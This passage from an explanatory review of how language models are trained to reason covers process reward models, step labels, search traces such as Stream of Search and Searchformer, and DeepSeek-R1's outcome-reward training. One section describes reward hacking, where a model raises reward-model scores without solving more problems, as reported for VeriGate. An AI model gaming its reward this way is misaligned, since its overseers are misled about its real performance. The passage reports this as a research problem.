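The main ways of labelling steps would treat the bad opening differently.

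| Source of the label | What makes a step good | Label for 13 + 9 = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators for Uesato and colleagues | It is correct, and the solver won't have to undo it | Mistake |
| PRM800K labellers | It is correct and reasonable; for a positive label, it also makes progress | Neutral if the labeller sees the dead end, otherwise perhaps positive |
| Sampled continuations | The model often reaches the right answer from it | 0 of 8 |
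| Formal proof checker | It follows from what came before | Correct |

The first row mixes validity and promise because the instructions defined a major mistake as either incorrect information or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. In the last row, the checker is a program such as Lean, which accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels grounded in Lean to train a model that reads proofs written in ordinary language. Such labels are reliable about validity, but a proof checker also accepts correct steps that serve no purpose.

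### Progress from one step to the next

The value of a step depends partly on the steps before it. If a solver has already reached an easy position, almost anything they write next will score highly, including a sentence that restates the problem. To give each step credit for its own contribution, one can subtract the value before the step from the value after it:

progress = value after the step − value before it

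Suppose the model solves the make-24 problem in 3 of 8 attempts from the start. The step 13 − 9 = 4 scores 2/8 because it raises the chance of success to 5/8, while 13 + 9 = 22 scores −3/8 because it lowers the chance to zero. Restating the problem scores about zero. In reinforcement learning, this change in the chance of success is called the step's *advantage*.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, used this idea to learn from failed solutions. They first fine-tuned models on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that performance improved slowly with more data. On the MATH collection, the error rate scaled roughly as the dataset size to the power −0.05, so ten times as much data would remove only about 11 per cent of the errors.

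Training on many more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues blame solutions that reach the right answer despite wrong or irrelevant steps. These solutions pass the answer check, and the model learns to repeat their bad steps.

They then added wrong solutions, each cut off at the "first pit", their term for the first step from which the model can be expected to fail however it continues. They trained the model to prefer a correct solution to this truncated wrong one. This worked about as well as training on eight times as many synthetic problems. Pairing correct solutions with arbitrary wrong ones brought little improvement as the dataset grew, which suggests that the choice of step mattered, not just the presence of failures.

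Setlur and colleagues' data therefore includes something like an abandoned branch, although the model that wrote the wrong solution did not abandon it. A program found where the solution went wrong by sampling continuations and comparing their answers with the known one.

### Errors in automatic labels

A value based on a few continuations is noisy. If a model succeeds from some position one time in ten, eight continuations will all fail 43 per cent of the time, and the step will look like a dead end. More continuations reduce the noise but take more computation. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step already requires 80 continuations.

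Even an exact value would describe only one model's chances of reaching the answer. An expert's unusual opening might score zero because the model doesn't know how to use it. A false statement may score high because a strong model can ignore it, or correct it later, and still reach the answer. In the mask problem, the false claim about days in a day would probably score high because the number that follows is right.

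In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) credit a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues with the objection that a right answer can follow from a wrong step. They also report how well different models do on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a model both finds mistakes and accepts sound solutions. OmniMath problems are much harder than GSM8K problems.

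| Model | Source of training labels | GSM8K | OmniMath | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None (prompt only) | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
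| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcomes, as an implicit reward | 52.6 | 14.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcomes, with TIPS | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None (prompt only) | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcomes, with TIPS | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None (prompt only) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The first two rows start from the same base model. Labels from sampled continuations are nearly as good as human labels on school problems but almost useless on OmniMath. Part of the reason may be that ProcessBench tests whether a step is valid, while these labels record whether the model can reach the right answer from it. The two differ more often on hard problems, because the model fails from many positions that contain no error. The training sets also differ in other respects, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone.

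Human labels don't solve the problem of harder questions either. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that process reward models generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step did better. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, shown in the table, o1-mini likewise scored higher than every trained process reward model.

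### Step judgements learned from outcomes

If an outcome reward model learns something about steps without being shown any step labels, as Uesato and colleagues found, developers might be able to dispense with the labels. One approach is the *implicit process reward*, which the 2025 method PRIME uses during reinforcement learning. It trains a model on outcomes but defines the score of a solution in a particular way:

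score = β · log [ p(solution under the trained model) / p(solution under a reference model) ]

Here β is a constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms within a step gives that step its own score.

But training on outcomes checks only the total. A wrong solution can get a low total even if the lowest terms don't fall on the step with the error. Fan and colleagues trained such a model on 3,200 solutions, and it averaged 26.7 on ProcessBench. Before this training, the same model had scored 63.8 when asked to judge the steps. With 197,000 solutions, the implicit reward reached only 41.5.

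In Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), the model reads a candidate solution, writes out its reasoning about it, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but reinforcement learning strengthens everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including its reasoning and step labels.

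One candidate solution evaluates 0 raised to an enormous power as 1 by misapplying the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. Even before being trained with rewards for correct verdicts, a small model identified that the solution had swapped the base and exponent, marked the step as wrong and rejected the answer. Fan and colleagues expected the rewards to make this kind of checking more common.

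They support the idea with an inequality:

information about the step labels in the model's reasoning ≥ A − B − C

The three terms on the right are amounts of uncertainty, which one can measure in bits:

- A is how uncertain the verdict is before the model starts to reason.
- B depends on how often the final verdict is wrong. It is zero if the verdict is always right and one bit if it is no better than a coin toss.
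- C is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if someone revealed which steps are correct.

If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, B is 0.47 bits. If A is 0.9 bits and C is 0.2, the reasoning must then contain at least 0.23 bits about the step labels. The bound becomes useless if the model can guess the verdict at a glance, or if correct steps don't guarantee success. It also applies to the information in the reasoning as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that the labels the model prints are right. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from tests.

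The evidence is good on ProcessBench, where TIPS used 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong to raise one small model's score from 63.8 to 77.7 and another's from 60.3 to 85.2. Both models already had considerable skill at checking mathematics, so the training seems to have drawn out and improved an existing ability. The average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points on tasks where a model uses tools or converses with a user, and one model's score fell slightly on one of the four sets. These tasks use a different measure, but the inequality would suggest smaller gains if success on them depends less closely on each step being correct.

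### When step scores become rewards

Choosing among finished solutions exploits a reward model's errors only to a limited extent, because the solutions don't change in response to its scores. Reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the problem-solving model to produce higher-scoring solutions. If the reward model is biased toward a certain style, for example, training can make the problem-solving model produce that style more often without solving more problems. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

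Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, show that when the reward is a process reward model's score for the whole solution, the scores rise during training while the number of right answers stays flat. They also compared scores with correctness on three sets of problems. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on ordinary competition problems, but on the hardest set many correct solutions received low scores.

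They nevertheless wanted to use step scores because training on final answers has its own weakness. In the common method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training rewards attempts that do better than the group's average. If all G attempts get the same reward, none is better than average and the rewards teach the model nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

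p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, all eight of its attempts will fail 85 per cent of the time, leaving no signal to train on. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters got zero reward on every attempt for 79 per cent of the problems in a hard collection. After a full pass of training, the figure was 78 per cent.

VeriGate therefore uses the process reward model only when every attempt in a group fails. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the answer check alone determines the reward. When all fail, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. Each step thus gets credit for what it makes possible, so the sums reflect some of its promise even if the original scores recorded only validity. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average from these sums and divides by their spread, so a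 trick that raises or stretches all the scores for a problem equally brings no advantage.

This protects against only one kind of hacking. If step scores run from 0 to 1, a long solution can build up a larger sum than a short one. For example, two steps that score 0.9 each give the first step a total of 1.8, but four mediocre steps at 0.6 each give it 2.4. Subtracting the group average doesn't remove this bias towards length. Agrawal and colleagues report less reward hacking than with methods that optimise a single score, and average accuracy gains of about 20 per cent for a small model and 12 per cent for a larger one.

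In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) points out that adding up step scores rewards the wrong thing when a solution needs every step to be right. If each of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all are correct is only 37 per cent. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, reflects the need for every step to be right, but one unfairly low score can then give a good solution a low total score. Agrawal and colleagues chose sums partly for that reason. Emadi suggests starting with sums, which are easier for a model to learn from, and moving to products as the model improves.

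### How much an outcome reveals about a step

The experiments don't show whether step labels provide something that outcomes never could, or just reduce the amount of data needed. Theorists have reached different answers under different assumptions.

Emadi's paper covers factories as well as language models. If a silicon wafer fails its final test after 50 stages of production, the manufacturer wants to know which stage caused the failure. Each later stage blurs the effect of the earlier ones, because good and bad wafers end up in similar conditions. If a fraction η of the signal remains after each stage, the signal from k stages before the end is proportional to η^k, and the number of final tests needed to detect it grows exponentially with k.

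The greatest distance at which outcomes still reveal a step's quality is what Emadi calls the critical horizon. A simplified formula reproduces the paper's examples:

horizon ≈ log(n · Δ²) / log(1/η)

where n is the number of outcomes and Δ² the strength of the signal. With 10,000 tested wafers, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the first stages of a 50-stage line are out of reach. A hundred times as many wafers would extend it only to about 75. If η is 0.9, the original 10,000 are enough for 72 stages.

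For a language model, the stages are reasoning steps. Sampling many attempts from the same position has limited value because attempts by one model tend to fail together. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, even thousands of attempts give no more information than ten independent ones. Feedback at intermediate steps restarts the decay. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, these checks work best when evenly spaced, so a developer with a limited budget for labels would check every few steps instead of concentrating on the end.

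Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about outcome supervision. According to Emadi's summary, they showed that outcome and process supervision are equivalent up to a polynomial factor in standard reinforcement learning problems if concentrability is bounded. Concentrability is roughly how much more often a good solver would reach some position than the solver that produced the data. When it is small, the data already covers what a good solver would do, so step labels can moderately reduce the amount of data needed but can't make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable.

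The two results don't contradict each other, since Emadi's model allows concentrability to grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step a good solver makes the right choice twice as often as the solver in the data. After 30 steps, it follows the right path about a billion times as often. In practice, the value of step labels therefore depends on how different the available attempts are from good ones. Outcomes may be nearly as informative as step labels for short problems that a model already solves fairly often, but probably not for a long proof that it almost never completes.

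Emadi's analysis of reasoning also assumes that a solution succeeds only if every step is correct. That assumption fits a finished solution, but a search trace can contain several bad ideas and still succeed because the solver drops them. Neither multiplying step scores nor counting correct steps describes such a trace properly.

### What step labels leave out

Step labels nearly always record human judgements of a model's ideas. In PRM800K, a version of GPT-4 wrote the steps, and the team favoured wrong solutions that its current reward model had rated highly. A labeller who marks one of these steps as negative might never have considered it, and the dataset doesn't show which approaches that person would have tried and dropped. The one partial exception is the first phase of the project, which produced about 5 per cent of the labels. In that phase, labellers could write their own step if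 all the model's suggestions were bad.

The labels also fail to reward recovery from mistakes. Lightman and colleagues' labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the data contains nothing about how to recover from one. Under the rule that Uesato and colleagues used, every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect. A player who tries 13 + 9, sees that it won't work, goes back and solves the puzzle would get no credit for the steps after the mistake. A trace can avoid this problem by presenting each idea as a test. In one PRM800K-style example, the model looks for a number whose square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. It tries 3, notes that this fails, and then succeeds with 5. Every statement is true, so a process reward model can accept the whole search.

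A label also doesn't include the reason for the judgment. In the problem with the two bags, a useful correction would explain that Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from. A negative label indicates only that the count of five is wrong, and the model would have to work out why from other examples. Models such as those trained with TIPS write explanations for their labels, but they generate these reasons themselves, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a person would agree with them.

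The labels also don't rank the valid options. PRM800K's labellers worked without a reference solution so that they would accept any reasonable route, and two very different routes can both be labelled positive at every step. To learn which route an expert prefers, one would have to look at the expert's own choices, as inverse reinforcement learning does when it infers a person's goals from their actions.

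## Traces that keep the abandoned attempts

A step label rates one idea at a time, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from a comparison of all the moves open to it, including the ones it rejected. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, given only the rules and no human games.

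### Rejected moves with a weight attached

AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a value for the position, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. At each turn of a simulation it adds two numbers for every move and picks the move with the highest total. One is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, and the other is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. Apart from a factor that grows slowly during the search, *Diversifying AI* (2023) gives the bonus as

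bonus = p · √N / (1 + n)

where p is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that took this move. The bonus shrinks with each visit, so a move keeps attracting visits only if it leads to good positions.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations. The training target for each move is its share of the visits, π = n / N.

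| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 5 | 0.05 |

As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, each training example consists of the position, these shares and the final result of the game. Training then reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the result, v is the value the network predicted, and the sum runs over the legal moves. The second term is the same loss that language models use, except that the target covers several moves instead of a single token.

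In the example, training pushes A up towards 0.70, B down slightly and C down a lot. If the record held only the move played, the targets would be 1, 0 and 0, and training would treat a decent second choice the same as a bad move. The visit counts also reflect how bad C looked. If the slow-growing factor is 1, C's bonus has risen to 0.33 by the end and A's has fallen to 0.07. For the search to keep choosing A, the positions after C must have been worth about 0.26 less on average than those after A.

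This record of judgement is incomplete. A move to which the network assigns a low probability gets few visits, so a low share of visits can mean either that the search refuted the move or that it barely explored it. The target also covers only the first move of each continuation, so it omits the replies that refuted C. Silver and colleagues also mention a greedy version, which gives all the weight to the most visited move.

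### The whole search as text

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, point out that AlphaZero and similar programs learn from the output of a search but not from its internal steps. They trained transformers on those steps, using traces from A-star, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each square of a maze that it might explore, A-star records the cost of getting there from the start and an estimate of the distance still to go. It always continues from the square where the sum of the two is smallest. The trace has a line for each square the algorithm adds to its list of squares to explore or finishes with. Each line includes both numbers, so a reader can check why the algorithm tried one square before another. The trace ends with the shortest path.

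Models trained on these traces solved new mazes more often than models trained only on the shortest paths, even when the path-only models were several times larger and had ten times as many examples. The traces were thousands of tokens long, but the models trained on them reproduced them exactly for more than 90 per cent of test mazes. Given enough data, the path-only model caught up with the weakest model trained on traces.

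Lehnert and colleagues then shortened the traces. They had the trained model write several for each training puzzle, kept those that were shorter than the original and ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on them. The resulting model, Searchformer, optimally solved 93.7 per cent of new puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto docks in which one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It also used up to 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than A-star, so although abandoned branches had helped the model learn to search, it no longer needed all of them.

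Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a version of make 24 in which the target varies. They wrote programs that follow 12 simple search strategies and saved 500,000 of the resulting traces as text. Only 57 per cent of the traces reach the target, but the training data also includes the rest.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, print a short trace in the same format, which starts from 11, 22, 78 and 96 with a target of 16. In abbreviated form, it goes:

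1. 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 18 and 22.
2. 22 − 11 = 11, leaving 11 and 18. 18 − 11 = 7, which is wrong. 18 + 11 = 29, also wrong. Go back to 11, 18 and 22.
3. 18 − 11 = 7, leaving 7 and 22. 22 − 7 = 15, wrong. 22 + 7 = 29, wrong. Go back again.
4. 22 ÷ 11 = 2, leaving 2 and 18, and 18 − 2 = 16.

The finished solution would contain only 96 − 78, 22 ÷ 11 and 18 − 2. The trace adds the dead ends, but it still omits much of how the program chooses what to try. For example, the program never tries 18 × 11, presumably because it skips positions it rates as too far from the target, and the trace doesn't record skipped moves. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the programs' ratings of positions because they thought a model would then be more likely to develop its own and improve them with training.

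They trained one model from scratch on the traces and another on 500,000 finished solutions to the same problems, with the same number of training steps. The model trained on traces solved 51.3 per cent of new problems and the other solved 25.7 per cent, although the traces included only 285,000 correct solutions. The model trained on traces made about two arithmetic mistakes per trace, and the positions it visited didn't closely match those visited by any one of the 12 strategies.

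The model trained on traces may have done better partly because it had more tries. It could try dozens of options per problem before reaching its length limit, while the model trained on finished solutions wrote down only one attempt.

### Mistakes inserted on purpose

An easier way to get text with mistakes is to add them to finished solutions. *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024) tests this on computer-generated school word problems. A program sometimes inserts a wrong step before a correct one, such as starting to calculate a quantity whose inputs are still unknown, and then retracts it. Models trained on this text were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text.

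Even when the program inserted errors at a rate of one half, the models' correct solutions to the standard test problems contained at most about 0.05 unnecessary quantities on average, which suggests that the training did not teach them to make mistakes. The figures were similar when the wrong tokens stayed in the input but the models were not trained to produce them.

These inserted errors are random, but *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024) reports that many of a model's own errors are systematic. Some can be detected before the model writes its first step, because its internal state already marks a quantity as needed, or as ready to calculate, when it isn't. The benefit of the inserted errors therefore doesn't seem to depend on how closely they resemble the model's own.

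### One long search or many short attempts

Qin and colleagues asked whether search traces are useful enough to justify their length. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so part of the computation needed to write a trace grows with the square of its length. With the computation needed for one long trace, a model can make many short, independent attempts, and a program can check whether any is right.

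Qin and colleagues trained small models on Countdown in two ways. The backtracking model learned from 500,000 traces of depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before going back to the last choice. The direct model learned only from correct solutions, taken from the 285,000 traces that succeeded. They did the same for hard Sudoku puzzles, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. They then tested both kinds of model on 200 new problems per game, using equal amounts of computation.

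The direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of moves each puzzle takes. Countdown with four numbers takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. A solver that gets each move right 90 per cent of the time will complete three moves without error in 73 per cent of attempts, but fifty moves in only 0.5 per cent. Backtracking can save most of the correct moves from a failed attempt, which a solver loses if it starts afresh.

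To test this explanation, they changed the depth of both games. When they joined two Countdown puzzles together, the direct model's lead shrank and sometimes disappeared. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the larger backtracking model's lead shrank, but the result for a smaller model was unclear.

The traces also held the backtracking model back on Countdown. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems where depth-first search had made many, while the direct model solved most problems within ten attempts. The direct model improved with size, but the backtracking model didn't, probably because it was already close to the 57 per cent success rate of the search it was imitating. On Sudoku, where the search that produced the traces solved 98 per cent of puzzles, both kinds of model improved with size.

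Traces can also spell out too much. Qin and colleagues trained another model on traces without the last step of each line, so it had to work out that step without writing it down. With the full computing budget, it solved 124 of the 200 problems, compared with 102 for the original backtracking model, and did about as well as the direct model. But it failed on 19 problems the original had solved.

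The advantage of many short attempts depends on having a reliable way to check them. When Qin and colleagues took a majority vote instead of checking each attempt, the direct model did about as well on Countdown as it did with a single attempt. Its lead on Countdown may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on research problems without an answer key.

### What reinforcement learning changes

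Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models with GRPO on the same puzzles as before. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70 per cent of new problems with the full budget, more than the depth-first search it had learned from. Its pattern of mistakes also became less like that of depth-first search.

The direct model improved greatly on its first attempt, solving about 42 per cent of the problems, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped little. Nearly all the problems it now solved on the first attempt were ones it could previously solve within 64. This suggests that imitating a mediocre search can still be useful preparation, because the model learns to go back and try something else, and rewards can then improve its choices. Models can also start to backtrack during reinforcement learning without this preparation.

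Gandhi and colleagues found smaller gains of 5 or 6 percentage points when they trained their model further on its own results. The model could then solve about 36 per cent of a sample of training problems that the original programs had failed to solve, and about 4 per cent of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

Failed traces can also make a correct move easier to learn. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) first gave a Countdown model part of the solution as a hint. It solved 73 per cent of the training problems when given the first correct move and 92 per cent when given the first two. But the model assigned the resulting traces a lower probability than its usual ones, and Moon and colleagues worried that training on them would disrupt its ability to search.

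So they took a trace in which the model had failed, replaced one of its wrong branches with the correct next move, and let the model continue from there. The correct move came after some failed attempts, as it would in a real search. Training on these spliced traces raised accuracy by 13 per cent, and adding reinforcement learning brought the gain to 20 per cent. Like the expanded expert solutions of Mendes and colleagues, these traces are partly invented, since the model didn't find the correct move by itself.

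### Going back, with a reason

In a Stream of Search trace, returning to an earlier position is another line of text. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) made it a separate action in *Search, Fail, Recover*. At each turn, their model can add a step, give a final answer, or go back to a numbered earlier step and state why.

Training begins with correct solutions. The model then explores from various points in them while a checking program tests each step. When a branch breaks a rule or reaches a dead end, the software creates a training example in which the right response is to return to where the branch started, with a reason taken from the checker. Whenever the model goes back, the software replaces the failed branch in the model's input with a short summary of what went wrong.

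The table compares this with training on correct solutions alone. In the hidden graph task, the model must find a path to a goal but sees only the connections from its current node, so a permitted move can turn out to be wrong several moves later. In Blocksworld, the model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks.

| Task | Solved after training on correct solutions | Solved after training with failed branches |
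|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The hidden graph task almost requires backtracking, and correct paths contain no examples of it. The result shows that models don't learn backtracking from finished solutions, but not how useful backtracking is elsewhere. In Blocksworld, the model trained with failed branches solved nearly 700 tasks that the other model never solved, but backtracking helped with only about 11 per cent of them. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the additional correct branches that the model found while exploring.

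Keeping the summary of the failed branch improved results on Sudoku, probably because the model may repeat its mistake without it. Training on the failed branches three times instead of once made the model better at choosing where to return to, but usually lowered the number of puzzles it solved.

The reasons in this data are also narrow because they come from the checker. They can identify a broken rule or a dead end, but not why the branch had looked attractive or why another might be better. Beresnev and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small or synthetic tasks with exact checkers, and that the method may work less well where checking is weak or ambiguous.

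### Cleaning that removes the failures

Even when a computer records every step of a search, the failures may not reach the training data. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,235 traces of a language model answering questions by running code that looks up facts in Wikidata, a public database. The traces are intended as training data for smaller models.

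The researchers first discarded every trace that ended in a wrong answer, which removed 552 of the 1,224 attempts at complex questions and 1,567 of the 11,130 attempts at simple ones. They then deleted turns with errors if no later turn depended on them. This removed 10,042 error turns, about three quarters of them, and left 3,624.

Some of those turns were probably coding mistakes with little to learn from, like the calculation errors that Simonds and Lau removed from their transcripts. But a rule that deletes every error that no later step depends on can also delete a sensible idea that didn't work out, which is often what an abandoned branch is.

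Chenene and colleagues also gave the model clues about the route to the answer while it was working, then removed the clues from the published traces. They acknowledge that giving clues favours direct routes with few dead ends. Removing them also hides the reason for some of the model's choices. The model may go straight to the right database entry because of a clue that is missing from the data used to train other models.

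Every question in the collection has a fixed answer, so no trace shows a case where the right decision is to report that there is no answer. Chenene and colleagues plan to add such questions. They have not yet trained a model on the data, so it is too early to tell how much the filtering matters. Gandhi and colleagues did include their unsuccessful traces, 43 per cent of the total, when they trained the better of their two models, but they didn't test how it would have done without those traces.

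### Programs' searches and people's searches

Nearly all of this evidence comes from searches by programs, which differ from experts' searches. In one trace that Gandhi and colleagues print, the program has to make 18 from 24, 36, 44 and 74. It starts with 74 − 44 = 30 and later lists 36 − 24 = 12, which would leave 30 and 12. A person would probably see at that point that 30 − 12 is 18, but the program works through 24 other operations first because it lists the options at each level before going deeper.

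A computer can produce hundreds of thousands of complete search traces, but the order of the steps follows a fixed rule. A person's search is selective, and the record of it has gaps. Records of human searches are also much scarcer. Wurgaft and colleagues have about one usable recording of someone playing make 24 for every hundred traces in Gandhi and colleagues' dataset.

The gains from programs' traces may therefore not carry over to experts' traces. Du and colleagues saw no benefit from including obstacles in solutions, but their volunteers had reconstructed those obstacles. None of these experiments compares a model trained on a large record of experts' real dead ends with one trained on the same experts' finished solutions. Programs also can't supply traces for every subject. Gandhi and colleagues note that writing a search algorithm that solves the problem isn't always feasible, and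 nobody has one for an open research question.

Experimental science has records of failed attempts because chemists write down reactions that don't work, even if they never publish them. Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, used notebooks from their laboratory at Haverford College to predict which combinations of chemicals would form crystals. The data covered nearly 4,000 experiments, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016), and the team had to transcribe the failures from unpublished notes. They also added the ingredients' physical and chemical properties so that they could use a model to look for patterns across different reactions.

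ChemistryViews reports that 89 per cent of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78 per cent for experienced chemists. The model did as well with unfamiliar ingredients as with ingredients similar to those in its training data. The comparison with chemists doesn't measure how much the failed reactions in the training data contributed, because that would require a comparison with a model trained only on successes. But a model can hardly learn to distinguish reactions that work from reactions that fail without examples of failures.

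The failed reactions were useful without any account of the chemists' thinking, because each experiment has a clear outcome and a list of ingredients that a computer can compare with others. A mathematician's failed approach has no such standard form. The notebook data still doesn't show why a chemist expected a reaction to work, or why they tried it before something else.

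## Reasoning that models produce for themselves under outcome rewards

Most training methods described so far need a person or a program to write out or mark the steps, but reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this method, including the new behaviors its model developed.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a large model fresh from pre-training. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic, with a short instruction to write its reasoning first and then its answer. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step worked like this:

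1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer, which it checked against the answer key or by running the code. It also gave a reward for keeping to the required layout.
3. The program compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question.
4. Training made the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison in the third step is the GRPO method that Agrawal and colleagues and Qin and colleagues also used. It gives each attempt an advantage:

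advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the layout and four are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

For each attempt, training then tries to increase

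min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

where the ratio is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping keeps the ratio within fixed limits, so there is nothing to gain from making a good attempt much more probable in one go. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

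Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. In make 24, a model that tries 13 + 9, gives up on it and then finds 24 gets the same reward as a model that goes straight to the solution. Under Uesato and colleagues' step labels, it would get less. If models succeed more often when they catch a mistake and start again than when they carry on, outcome rewards make starting again more common, even though they don't target it directly.

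Training took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7 per cent. The model's reasoning grew steadily longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches. In one trace, the model squares an equation twice, writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", calls this an "aha moment" and returns to the original equation.

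### Why DeepSeek avoided human-written reasoning

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek decided not to train on people's reasoning first. They wrote that it is hard to collect in large quantities, brings in people's biases, and may keep a model from getting better than the examples it imitates. They added that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking. Gowers has much the same complaint about published proofs, but he wants to fix the data, whereas DeepSeek tried to do without it. Du and colleagues got poor results from volunteers' solutions, which fits DeepSeek's view.

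Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's model beat models trained conventionally on human demonstrations. But they also say that such demonstrations often lack the reflection and checking that the model developed, so the result provides little evidence about how well a good record of human searching would work.

Rewarding only right answers does not train a model to write for human readers, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For this reason, the researchers did use examples for the next model, DeepSeek-R1. They began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style, then carried out further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The finished model scored 79.8 per cent on the same AIME problems, hardly more than R1-Zero. A reward for sticking to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly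 lowered performance.

### Where the searching comes from

R1-Zero learned to search from its pre-training text as well as from answers. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this text contained a significant amount of reasoning, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. They think pre-training enabled the model to write plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then selected the good ones.

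In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting model matters. They trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same rewards on Countdown, the game from *Stream of Search*. Both were poor at it at first. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 30 per cent for Llama.

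The researchers had another model look for four habits in the answers: checking a result, backtracking, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

To see whether these habits caused the difference, they first fine-tuned the models on a small number of Countdown examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only then applied the rewards. The type of example made a large difference to Llama:

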